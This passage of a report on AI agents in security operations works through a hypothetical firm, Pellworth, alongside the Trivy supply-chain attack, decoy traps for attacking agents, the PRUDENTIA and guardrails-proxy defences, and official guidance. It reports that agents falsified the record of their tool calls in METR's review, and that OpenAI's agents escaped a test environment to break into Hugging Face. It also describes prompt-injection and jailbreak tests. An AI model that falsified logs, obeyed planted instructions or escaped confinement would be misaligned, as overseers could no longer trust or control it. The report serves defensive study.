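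METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact the report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so the record showed one command while another ran. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Shah and Kathrotia's advice to keep records where agents cannot change them is especially important when agents try to fool whoever checks those records.

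### Decoys that mislead attacking agents

Attacking agents also read their instructions and their surroundings in one stream of text, so defenders can plant misleading text for them to find. An ordinary decoy raises an alarm when someone touches it. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, adds material meant to change what the agent does next, and calls these traps context bombs.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes tests of nine such traps against seven models, which had up to two hours to attack a controlled cloud environment. One trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Some agents treated it as true and stopped early, leaving the targets untouched. In another trap, GLM 5.3 went through 825 pages built from the same six fragments, although it identified the supply as effectively endless.

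Traps that mislead AI agents with fake targets cut attackers' success by up to 91% and made each success 23 times as expensive, according to *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026). The effects varied between models. With all nine traps, OpenAI's Astra spent nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. But when Tracebit used only one trap, a fake report, Astra reached its objectives sooner than it did with no traps.

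If a 91% reduction applied to the earlier example, each disguised attack would have a 0.09% chance of success instead of 1%, and the chance that at least one of 300 succeeded would fall from 95% to about 24%. The attacker would need about 3,300 attempts to get back to 95%. The effect on cost could matter more, because the criminal who spent $1,000 for each break-in worth $20,000 would now spend $23,000 and lose money. A spy agency, or a criminal expecting $200,000 from each break-in, would still have reason to continue.

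These are the best results from a vendor's own tests, and attackers can adapt by warning their agents about such traps or having a person check what the agents find. Pellworth would also need to keep its own agents from treating the decoys as real. A triage agent that read the fake report might ignore an attack on a real server.

Some earlier traps worked by triggering a model's safety refusals, but attackers can remove these refusals from models they run themselves. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that new decoy text stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and a version of it without refusals. In 82 test attacks, versions without refusals gained administrator rights 2.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the original. Removing refusals may therefore have made the model a worse attacker, but with so few runs, 2.3% is presumably a single success.

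### Should defenders build attacking agents?

Zhuo and colleagues argue that restrictions on models are not enough, and that defenders must develop agents that can attack. Filtered training data, refusals and guardrails do little against someone who runs and retrains a model privately. Defenders already hire people to attack their systems, but without agents that can attack too, they will struggle to predict attacks on thousands of targets at once. The paper proposes tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained to find real vulnerabilities, and rules that confine those agents to audited test environments. Developers would then use what the agents discovered to train separate agents that can only defend.

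The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument, because guardrails stopped the defenders from using commercial models while the attacking agents kept working. It also shows the proposal's main weakness, which is that the safety of confining attacking agents to test environments depends on how well the confinement works. The agents in the break-in were taking a test of offensive skill in an environment that should have contained them. A more capable agent is more useful to the defender but also more dangerous if it escapes.

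Models already find flaws faster than people can repair them, so an agent that only found more of them would help defenders little. An agent that showed which flaws an attacker could exploit would help maintainers decide what to fix first.

Pellworth could get some of this benefit by running an attacking agent against a copy of its booking software on a machine with no patient data, no working keys and no route to the internet. This test would probably have found the fault that let any dentist download another practice's patient list. It would not show how an intruder might move from the booking software to payroll, because the copy would have no payroll system to reach.

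## Defensive automation used against its owner

Pellworth's pipelines hold keys to its servers, can lock its accounts, and act without waiting for a person. An attacker who can't take control of them may still be able to make them do damage, for example by tampering with a component they fetch and trust or by triggering a response that hurts the company.

Like hijacking, which depends on misleading a model, these attacks turn a defender's permissions against their owner, but they work even when no model is involved. Even if planted text could never influence Pellworth's agents again, a pipeline that ran a tampered scanner would still leak its keys, and attackers could still trigger a playbook that locks accounts under attack.

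*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) considers an attacker who misleads an AI analyst into acting against a harmless machine. The damage is the same as when a playbook takes that action, but here a model that is harder to mislead would help.

### The Trivy compromise

Attackers stole a key from the Trivy project in February 2026. The project's maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its keys and passwords, but they did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) explains that the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a working key could have read the new ones. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that some of the attacker's access survived.

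On 19 March, the attacker used a service account, a type of account used by software rather than a person, to start Aqua's own release automation. The attacker had changed the release to include malicious code and skip a validation step. The automation built this version of Trivy and published it through the project's usual channels.

The attacker also altered trivy-action, a component that many pipelines use to start the scanner. Pipelines usually request it by a version label, which points to a particular state of the code on GitHub. Anyone with write access can usually move a label. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 labels to malicious versions of the code, so even a company that had deliberately stayed on an old version received malicious code.

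When a pipeline ran the scanner, the malicious code searched the machine for passwords and keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to the attacker. It also let the real scan run, so the pipeline appeared to finish normally. The maintainers removed the malicious version of Trivy after about three hours and the last of the altered labels after about twelve. On 22 March, the attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, where they stayed for about ten hours.

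Some of the stolen keys enabled further attacks. The developers of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, used Trivy in their pipeline. According to The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool*, the malicious scan stole the key they used to publish their software, and the attackers then published malicious versions of LiteLLM.

Aqua and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, link the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reported in April that the security company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments. Investigators estimate that the group's whole campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and led to cleanup costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*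 (Otto, 2026). Australian police charged two men on 26 August over their alleged roles in the group.

### Six days at the European Commission

One of the stolen keys belonged to the European Commission and controlled part of the cloud service behind its public websites. CERT-EU gives these dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | The attacker obtains the key and uses it to look for others |
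| 24 March | The Commission's SOC receives alerts about possible misuse of the account and unusually heavy traffic |
| 25 March | The Commission disables the key and informs CERT-EU |
| 27 March | The Commission discloses the breach |
| 28 March | ShinyHunters, an extortion group, publishes the stolen data |

The intrusion went unnoticed for five days, and the key worked for about six. The published data was 91.7 GB compressed, or 340 GB uncompressed, and related to websites of up to 71 clients, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and 51,992 files of outgoing email. Most of these were automatic notifications with little content, but some may have quoted messages from members of the public. The attacker took no websites offline, and CERT-EU found no sign of movement into the Commission's other cloud accounts.

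Aqua published a warning and a list of safe versions on 20 March, so the Commission could have known from then on that its keys were at risk. A program that immediately replaced every key within Trivy's reach might have limited the theft. CERT-EU does not say when the data was taken, but the heavy traffic on 24 March suggests that at least some of it was taken after the warning. Replacing the stolen key alone would not have been enough, because the attacker had used it to add a new key to an existing user's account.

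### Which steps depended on automation

Access survived in March because the old keys were not cancelled together. Automation would probably have helped, because a program can cancel a whole list of keys at once.

Publishing the malicious version depended on automation, because the service account could start a release by itself. A maintainer asked to approve the release would presumably have known that the team had not planned one.

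Automation also let a short attack reach many victims. Someone who updates a scanner by hand once every thirty days, at a random time, has a 12 in 720 chance, or 1.7%, of updating it during a particular twelve-hour period. A pipeline that fetches the scanner for every code change will almost certainly fetch it during that period if developers are working.

The Next Web reports that the Commission's automated pipeline fetched the malicious version, while CERT-EU says only that it arrived through normal update channels. The timing supports The Next Web's account, because the malicious code was available from 18:43 on a Thursday until 06:40 the next morning, Brussels time, when few people would have been installing updates by hand.

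But anyone who installed it by hand would probably have missed the change too. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* notes that moving a label leaves the name, dates and description on GitHub's release page unchanged. The attacker also copied authors' names and dates from genuine old changes. The clues included missing digital signatures and changes dated 2021 that built on code from March 2026, but few developers would look for them before a routine scan.

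Automated detection limited an attack that other automation had spread, and found it sooner than a person reading the scan results would have. On 19 March, CrowdStrike, a security company, noticed a jump in alerts from its customers' build machines. Its detector identified a script that was collecting and sending out credentials, and blocked it on machines with that protection turned on. CrowdStrike sells the detector and does not report how many customers it protected.

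### When a correct playbook locks everyone out

Now suppose nobody has tampered with anything. Pellworth's playbook locks any account after five wrong passwords in ten minutes, and the account stays locked until one of Pellworth's six administrators unlocks it. This is a sensible way to stop password guessing.

An attacker who knows the user names of six administrators enters five wrong passwords for each. After these 30 attempts, the playbook has locked all six accounts, and nobody who could unlock them can sign in. If the attacker also controls a payroll clerk's account, the SOC may see the intrusion but have no administrator who can shut down the affected server.

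All the components have worked as designed. The logs are accurate, and the alerts are correct, because someone really is trying wrong passwords on those accounts. The chance that a hostile item causes a bad action, $p$ in the earlier formula, is close to 1 here because the playbook is supposed to respond. A better model, or even a perfect detector, would not lower it.

Changing the playbook's lock duration or its limit on wrong passwords helps little. If the locks expired after 30 minutes, the attacker could renew all six with 30 attempts every half hour, or one a minute. If the playbook allowed 50 wrong passwords instead of five, the attacker would need 300 attempts, which is still very few for a program. The higher limit would also give someone who was really trying to guess a password ten times as many tries.

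Having a person approve each lock might not prevent this either. Each request would look reasonable on its own, and an analyst might approve several before noticing that they were all for administrators. The playbook needs a rule that limits the total effect of the locks, such as never locking the last administrator, or Pellworth needs an emergency account that outsiders cannot reach.

Koutidis and colleagues' filter raised the share of hostile inputs caught from 25% to 94.5%, but the wrong passwords contain no planted instructions for it to find. Their system also limits the AI analyst to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and checks that each action is in the correct form, but disabling an administrator would pass that check. Their limit on the number of actions in each cycle would be more useful because it could slow the lockout enough for someone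 to intervene.

Practitioners disagree about how much a wrong response matters. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and one said that an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is a good argument for letting software lock a payroll clerk's account, but it assumes that an administrator can still sign in.

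### Forged sources and provoked false alarms

Pellworth's lockout is invented, but someone used a similar method against Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays, which are computers run by volunteers. In October 2024, hosting companies began to receive complaints that Tor relays were attacking other machines. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024) reports that most of the relays had sent no such traffic. An attacker had sent traffic under the relays' forged addresses to networks that file complaints, sometimes automatically.

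The source address of an opening connection request is easy to forge, but completing a login with a forged address is much harder because the reply goes to the address's real owner. A member of the NANOG mailing list for network operators wrote that one company was sending automatic complaints about single opening requests without filtering out forged ones. Its software had detected real requests but attributed them to the wrong machines. If the company had complained only about completed connections, most of the forgeries would have had no effect.

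According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post from the Tor Project, the attack took a few relays offline temporarily and did not affect users. The project announced that its partners had found the source and shut it down on 7 November, but relay operators replied that forged traffic continued. One operator had dealt with two internet providers, the first of which asked questions before acting, while the second closed the relay immediately. This is only one person's experience, but it shows how a provider's response can determine whether a false complaint does any damage.

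Attackers can also provoke false alarms about harmless data. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) describes how an attacker can learn the patterns an antivirus program searches for and place them in ordinary files, which the program then blocks or deletes. The researchers used this to cover up password guessing, delete a user's emails and remove browser cookies. At Pellworth, an intruder might enter such a pattern as the user name in a failed login, so that the antivirus program deletes the log that recorded the attempt.

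The 2013 attack on Microsoft produced a faulty detection pattern. The 2016 attacks left the antivirus program's patterns unchanged and added matching text to the victim's data, so removing false training data would not stop these attacks. Pellworth could have the program set suspicious log files aside for review instead of deleting them.

Attackers can also exploit language models' guardrails. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make guardrails reject legitimate requests. An intruder could do the same to a SOC by leaving text that its AI analyst will refuse to process. Hugging Face ran into such refusals after its July break-in, although nobody is known to have intended them.

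An attacker may also want the defenders to turn off a response. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" attacker who keeps raising alarms until administrators disable or ignore them, perhaps to prepare for another attack. If Pellworth suspended its lockout playbook after a week of disruption, the attacker could then try to break into accounts by guessing passwords.

### The CrowdStrike outage

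An accident in July 2024 showed how much damage a single automatic update can do. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system to watch for attacks, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July, the company sent Windows machines an update that made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to some of their systems.

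CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon as a precaution, but that setting did not cover the type of file in the faulty update, so they received it anyway. In 2026, staying on old versions of trivy-action also failed to protect companies.

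The CrowdStrike outage gives a rough idea of how many machines an attacker could reach through a similar update system, although it was not an attack and involved no AI agent. An attacker would first have to get past the vendor's own controls, as the Trivy attacker did with a service account. Unlike a crash, a well-disguised theft might go unnoticed for days.

### Weighing automatic updates against delay

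The usual reply is that these failures are rare, while automatic updates and responses prevent attacks every day. An intruder can get in through an unpatched flaw, or by guessing a password if nobody blocks the attempts. After the breach, CERT-EU advised verifying updates and pinning tools to exact versions, but also keeping everything up to date.

Suppose Pellworth considers waiting one day before installing each update. Let $b$ be the expected number of malicious or broken updates a year, and $c$ the share that others discover within the day. Let $u$ be the number of urgent security fixes a year, and $e$ the chance that an attacker exploits each flaw during the extra day. If either kind of failure costs the same, waiting is better when

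$$b \times c > u \times e.$$

The table compares two kinds of software, using illustrative figures.

| | Scanner inside the pipeline | Public booking server |
|---|---|---|
| Bad updates a year ($b$) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share discovered within a day ($c$) | 90% | 90% |
| Urgent fixes a year ($u$) | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of attack during the extra day ($e$) | 0.01% | 1% |
| Failures avoided by waiting ($b \times c$) | 0.045 | 0.045 |
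| Failures caused by waiting ($u \times e$) | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

Pellworth should install server updates immediately but delay scanner updates. Outsiders can reach the server at any time, but they would have to get something into the pipeline before they could exploit a flaw in the scanner.

The Trivy attack provides some evidence that delaying updates helps. Aqua's commercial products use a version that lags behind the public one and goes through a security review, and they never included the malicious release. But Aqua also builds them on separate systems with separate keys, so the delay may not be the only reason.

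A delay also has to start at the right time. Many of the altered labels pointed to changes with false dates from years earlier, so a pipeline that accepted anything more than a day old would have let them through. Pellworth would need to record a digital fingerprint of each component and start the delay whenever the fingerprint changed. A one-day delay would then have outlasted GitHub's longest estimate of about twelve hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) treats the attacks on its users as one period of more than three days, so a cautious company might prefer to wait four days.

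Pinning a component to an exact fingerprint avoids the problem of moved labels, but pins need maintenance. According to GitHub's advisory, some companies had pinned trivy-action to a version from before April 2025. That version was itself safe, but it could fetch a malicious copy of another component by its label.

Delaying updates has two further limits. CrowdStrike found the malicious code because its customers ran it, so if every company waited a day, someone would still have to test new versions first. Security tools also need prompt information about new attacks. Pellworth could delay updates to the scanner's program while still updating its list of known flaws, but updates of that kind can also be dangerous. A small file of detection content caused the CrowdStrike outage.

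Blocking too much also causes problems. The day after the Trivy attack, the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reported that only a small number of the foundation's projects used the affected component. The foundation still disabled a whole class of previously trusted build components as a precaution and warned that builds might fail.

Nobody has published good estimates of all four numbers in the inequality. A large vendor could measure how much waiting raises the risk of a break-in by randomly assigning some customers, with their consent, to receive updates a day late. The trial would have to be very large. If the delay raised break-ins from 2 to 4 a year per 10,000 customers, two groups of 1,000 would probably have no break-ins in a year. With 100,000 customers in each group, the expected numbers would be 20 and 40, a difference the vendor could probably detect.

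Adding customers would help much less in estimating how often bad updates occur. The 8.5 million crashes in July 2024 came from one mistake, so they count as one observation for this purpose. Estimating $b$ and $c$ requires records from many vendors over many years, including bad updates that the vendors caught before anyone else noticed.

The evidence on automatic responses is even thinner, partly because lockouts are easier to count than the break-ins they prevent. A SOC could record every automatic lock, whether the attack was real, and how long the owner went without access. Those records would show how the playbook performs in ordinary use, but not what happens when someone triggers it deliberately. Pellworth could test that by entering the 30 wrong passwords itself during a quiet period, with a working emergency account ready, and timing how long its administrators take to regain access.

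## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

Pellworth can rehearse a lockout but not every message an attacker might write, so it has to set its limits on the assumption that attackers will sometimes deceive its agents. Most of these limits raise $r$, the share of bad actions stopped in time, or reduce $L$, the loss from each one that is not stopped. They do not change $p$, the chance that a hostile item causes a bad action.

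### Five limits that hold when a model is deceived

An agent should have only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If it could write only to the folders that patches change, the logs would have survived.

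Narrow permissions reduce the damage from hijacking and stolen keys. They do not make decisions less opaque, and an agent with poisoned data can still misuse a permission it needs, such as closing alerts. They also cause delays whenever the agent meets a case nobody planned for and has to wait for access. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, adds that permissions granted for one task and then revoked are poorly suited to recurring tasks.

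The same brief describes a test that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An agent poses the greatest risk of data theft when it can reach private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Pellworth's triage agent needs the first two abilities, so it should lose the third. A hijacked agent then couldn't send out the payroll records, but it could still close an alert about someone else stealing them.

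A fixed list of allowed actions also limits the form of each action. An agent that can only choose "block this address" or "lock this account" cannot write its own commands, which removes the easiest route from hijacking to remote code execution. The list also makes the log easier to read, though the log still does not show why the agent chose an action. An attacker can still provoke a permitted action against the wrong target, as in the administrator lockout. Any repair not on the list has to wait for a person.

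Taking reversible steps first limits the harm from mistakes, whatever caused them, including false data and a playbook that an attacker has triggered on purpose. Poor visibility into the agent's actions weakens this protection, because nobody reverses an action they don't know about. Starting with reversible steps also delays a complete fix. After the agent ends an intruder's session, the intruder may still have a hidden program on the server until someone approves rebuilding it.

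Software can also label data that came from outsiders and apply the same label to everything derived from it. This helps most against hijacking, and it gives analysts a record of what influenced a decision. It helps against poisoned data only when the label is right. For example, a false page that an attacker added to Pellworth's guide through a contractor's account would look like trusted data. Tracking also slows the agent down, because it has to ask people more questions.

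All of these limits need a check outside the model, in ordinary software that text can't persuade to make an exception. An agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. A fixed rule takes a fraction of a second to apply, but it doesn't help when it allows the harmful action. A second model can do the checking instead, but it is slower and may miss the same problems as the first.

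None of the five stops criminals from running their own agents, although narrow permissions and isolation limit how far those agents get.

### PRUDENTIA: approving data instead of actions

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. When the agent combines two sources, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If the SOC and the IT department may read a log, and the SOC and the payroll office may read a salary record, only the SOC may read a summary of the two.

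Ordinary software checks each consequential action against these labels. The agent may act alone if its decision rests only on trusted data, or if it is sending data to people who already have the right to read it. A person decides on any other consequential action.

To keep its decisions trusted, the agent has to avoid reading strangers' text. The software replaces that text with a placeholder, which the planning model can pass to a tool or to a separate, isolated model. If the planning model needs the text itself, it must first explain why and list what it intends to do next. It can then read the text as untrusted, after which most consequential actions need approval, or ask a person to endorse the text as trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, which a person can endorse once instead of approving all ten jobs separately.

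They measure autonomy by how many tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ human decisions per task:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ human decisions}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

At $k=0$, this is the share of tasks the agent completes alone. The table shows results with OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. FIDES, the earlier system on which PRUDENTIA builds, uses the same labels but does not give its planning model the rules.

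| Design | Tasks completed with no human decision | Human decisions across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 decisions in total, against 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% against 75.7%.

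The second benchmark, WASP, plants hostile instructions in posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Across four models, the attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no human decisions and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. With o3-mini on Reddit, the share of tasks completed rose from 25.0% with the ordinary agent to 58.3% with PRUDENTIA, because the model can't be distracted by planted text it never reads.

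WASP suits this design unusually well because its agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, so it never needed to read what strangers had written. A triage agent has to read such text to do its job. No people took part in the AgentDojo evaluation. Kolluri and colleagues counted the decisions a person would have faced on harmless tasks and assumed that the person would have stopped any hostile action.

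Endorsement relies heavily on that assumption. Suppose an attacker has slipped a request to change a supplier's bank details into the list of ten jobs. An analyst who approves each action sees that request on its own. An analyst who endorses the whole email makes one decision instead of ten, but she has to spot the request among the other jobs, and if she misses it, the software will treat it as trusted. Nobody has measured whether people catch more attacks by approving each action or by endorsing the email, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

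At Pellworth, an analyst could endorse a supplier's notice after checking it with the supplier, but she could not sensibly endorse a log that an attacker may have written. The triage agent could instead have an isolated model read the log and return one of a few labels, which would keep planted instructions away from the agent that can lock accounts. The label might still be wrong, since false claims of authority misled GPT-4o mini even when it could give only a few answers. PRUDENTIA also treats its tools as trusted, so it would not have detected the tampered version of Trivy.

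### A proxy between alerts and responses

The system that Koutidis and colleagues built for a SOC relies on a fixed list of actions instead of labels. Its AI analyst can propose six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script that people wrote in advance. The analyst names the target but never writes the command. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right form, builds the command from a template and scans the result before sending it. A proxy, itself a language model, filters what the AI analyst reads and writes.

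The first test covered the filter alone. Koutidis and colleagues took 150 prompts from three public jailbreak collections and hid them in realistic log entries. They added 50 versions disguised with methods such as encoded text or lookalike letters. The filter caught 189 of the 200 hostile entries and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

The median time per request rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, because a request that passes needs three model calls instead of one. At 3,000 alerts a day, that is roughly 12 hours of computing on one machine, so the filter could keep up with a SOC's alerts. Koutidis and colleagues consider it too slow, however, for logins that would have to wait for its result. Putting a smaller model in front cut the median to 0.18 seconds but also lowered the detection rate to 58%.

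The 94.5% detection rate probably overstates the protection. The jailbreak collections test whether a model will break its developer's rules, but someone attacking a SOC wants the model to reach a false verdict. A planted note recommending a plausible but harmful repair looks quite different from a jailbreak prompt, and other filters missed nearly all such notes.

The second test ran three simulated attacks through the whole system, with every action waiting for a person's approval:

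| Simulated attack | Alerts | Actions proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks | Right action, right target |
| Program that gives an attacker remote control | 14 | 1 process stop | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Wrong action, account still enabled |

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that their design limited the effects of both failures. The software would have rejected the wrong target because it was not in the form of a process number, and blocking an address is a permitted action. The agent would indeed have done no damage, but the attacker's program would have kept running, and the intruder could have signed in to the same account from another address.

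The rejected target was also an easy case. If the agent had given the ID of a different, harmless process, the target would have passed the check on form. The list also includes an irreversible step, deleting a file.

Each proposal took between 19 and 58 seconds, much less than the 29 minutes that criminal intruders needed on average in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached. The FBI's *Countershift 01* takes that average from one security firm. Waiting for a person's approval could easily take longer than the model took to produce the proposal.

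### Which actions a person should approve

Suppose Pellworth's agents propose 600 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review properly. Reviewing all of them would take 20 hours, nearly half of the 46 hours the eight analysts have between them. Suppose also that 540 of the actions only read something, 48 change something but can be undone, and 12 cannot be undone. Reviewing only those 12 would take 24 minutes.

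The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that organisations class actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval before high-impact ones. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could classify a harmful action as routine.

This saves more than 19 hours a day, provided that the sorting is right and the reviewer really judges the 12 actions she sees.

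#### When the sorting is wrong

Some actions that look like reading also send data out. If an agent looks up a web address that contains stolen information, whoever runs the site receives that information. The Frontier Model Forum describes safeguards that developers have built against this kind of leak.

Closing an alert is harder to classify. Anyone can reopen the alert with a click, but in practice nobody does so without a reason to doubt the closure, and any money an intruder steals in the meantime is lost. If 300 of the 540 actions classed as harmless were closures, reviewing them all would add ten hours of work a day. Pellworth would have to review a sample and accept that some errors will last for weeks.

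Actions can also have side effects that their names do not suggest. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. 48 actions that are each reversible may also not be reversible together, as when a playbook locks every account that could undo the locks.

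Pellworth should therefore call an action reversible only if staff have undone it successfully in a test, somebody will notice a mistake in time, and that person will still have access. The FBI guide calls for similar evidence from an approved test in which an automatic protection takes effect and notifies someone, and the person responsible then reverses it.

Suppose the sorting still misfiles 5% of the 12 daily irreversible actions, so about 18 a month go ahead without review. If 1% of irreversible actions are harmful, Pellworth faces 3.6 harmful ones a month, and the misfiling lets through 0.18 of them, or about one every five and a half months. That average assumes harmful actions are misfiled only by chance, but an attacker who discovered which kind of action Pellworth had misfiled would use it every time.

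#### When the reviewer approves by habit

The other 3.4 harmful actions reach the reviewer. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and fewer as they handled more requests. A reviewer who sees only 12 requests a day might keep refusing about 17%. At that rate, she would stop 0.6 harmful actions a month and approve 2.8, about sixteen times as many as get through because of sorting errors.

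Shortening the queue is worthwhile, but it does not make a weak reviewer good at catching harmful actions. Real analysts should do better than testers who had nothing at stake, and the analysts in Bono's phishing trial caught 54% of the malicious emails that an agent had wrongly cleared. At that rate, the reviewer would still approve about 1.6 harmful actions a month.

Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people stop considering each request because there are so many. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals that users click through can create an "illusion of oversight". Neither reports how often this happens in security work, so Pellworth would have to measure its own rate.

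An organization could test its reviewers by planting one harmful request a day among the real ones. Software would block the planted request even if a reviewer approved it. If reviewers refused 27 of 30 in a month, their true refusal rate would probably lie between 73% and 98%. The test would take two minutes a day, and knowing that any request might be a test could make reviewers more careful.

Users of Claude Code reject its plans far more often than its individual requests, so Pellworth should probably present related actions as one plan. The software, rather than the agent, should describe each action, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading description.

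### Limits for Pellworth

| Action | Permission | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and the staff calendar | Agent alone, with no connection to outside sites | Software logs what it read and who wrote it |
| Close an alert | Agent alone, if records that outsiders cannot write support the verdict | Analysts review a random sample |
| End a session and lock an ordinary account | Agent alone, at most five accounts an hour | On-call analyst reviews each lock within the hour |
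| Lock an administrator's account | Analyst approves | Software never locks the last one |
| Take the booking server offline | Named manager decides | Written conditions, agreed in advance |
| Build and test outside code | Agent alone, on an isolated machine without keys | Pellworth rebuilds the machine after each run |
| Delete logs or change its own permissions | Never the agent | Software refuses the request |

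Under these rules, the agent could lock the payroll clerk's account at 3:10 without waking anyone first. The FBI guide says that blocking new sign-ins may leave an open session running, so the table pairs blocking sign-ins with ending open sessions. The guide also advises deciding in advance which protections may expire automatically. This lock should stay until the analyst has checked the case, because an automatic release at 4:10 would let the intruder back in.

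Each rule has a drawback. If an intruder took over twenty accounts at once, the agent would lock five and the other fifteen would wait for the analyst. Raising the limit to twenty would remove that delay, but it would also let a deceived agent lock out a third of the company's developers. Pellworth could set a higher limit at night, when a mistaken lock disrupts fewer people and an analyst takes longer to respond.

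The rule for closing alerts will probably take the most time. Many legitimate logins look harmless only because of details that the user's own machine supplied, such as the browser type, and alerts about those logins would now go to an analyst. If that added 30 alerts a day at five minutes each, reviewing them would take two and a half hours a day.

### Where the official guidance differs

The joint guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May is the strictest, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that excludes most SOC work, since logs contain sensitive data and disconnecting a machine is not low-risk.

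In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said it expected agents to become a powerful aid to defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and widen autonomy as their confidence grew, but it still wanted people to approve high-impact actions. In August, after the gym booking, its advice to individuals was again to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and keep a person involved.

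By late November, speed had become the main concern. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many US incidents in which attackers used agents to automate parts of their intrusions. It advises organisations to name people who may carry out containment steps approved and tested in advance. The FBI guide also lets software take some of those steps.

| Guidance | When people decide | Who or what then acts |
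|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on agents | Before each high-impact action | The agent |
| CISA alert | In advance | A named person |
| FBI guide | In advance, for narrow and reversible steps | Software, when set conditions occur |

The documents differ partly because the joint guidance covers the danger from an organisation's own agents, while the other two cover attackers. A SOC faces both problems, so it can't simply follow whichever document it prefers.

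According to the FBI's figures, data theft took 72 minutes or less in the fastest quarter of the intrusions that one firm investigated in 2025. If Pellworth needed twenty minutes to wake an analyst and explain the case, the analyst would often be in time to stop the theft, but she would have lost most of the 29 minutes before a typical intruder moves to a second machine. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes a harder case, in which someone at a small water utility gets an alert at 2 a.m. and may first have to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. Deciding that beforehand saves time without giving the agent more power.

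Approving steps in advance works for locking an ordinary account, because the conditions are easy to write down and the lock is easy to undo. It works badly for deleting data or shutting down a server. The FBI guide therefore does not let software or an on-call responder shut down an essential service unless whoever is in charge of it has agreed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly produced drafts and shared vocabulary. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its standard security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. An outline covering predictive AI was open for comment until February 2026. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a separate NIST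 series on identifying agents and controlling what they may access.

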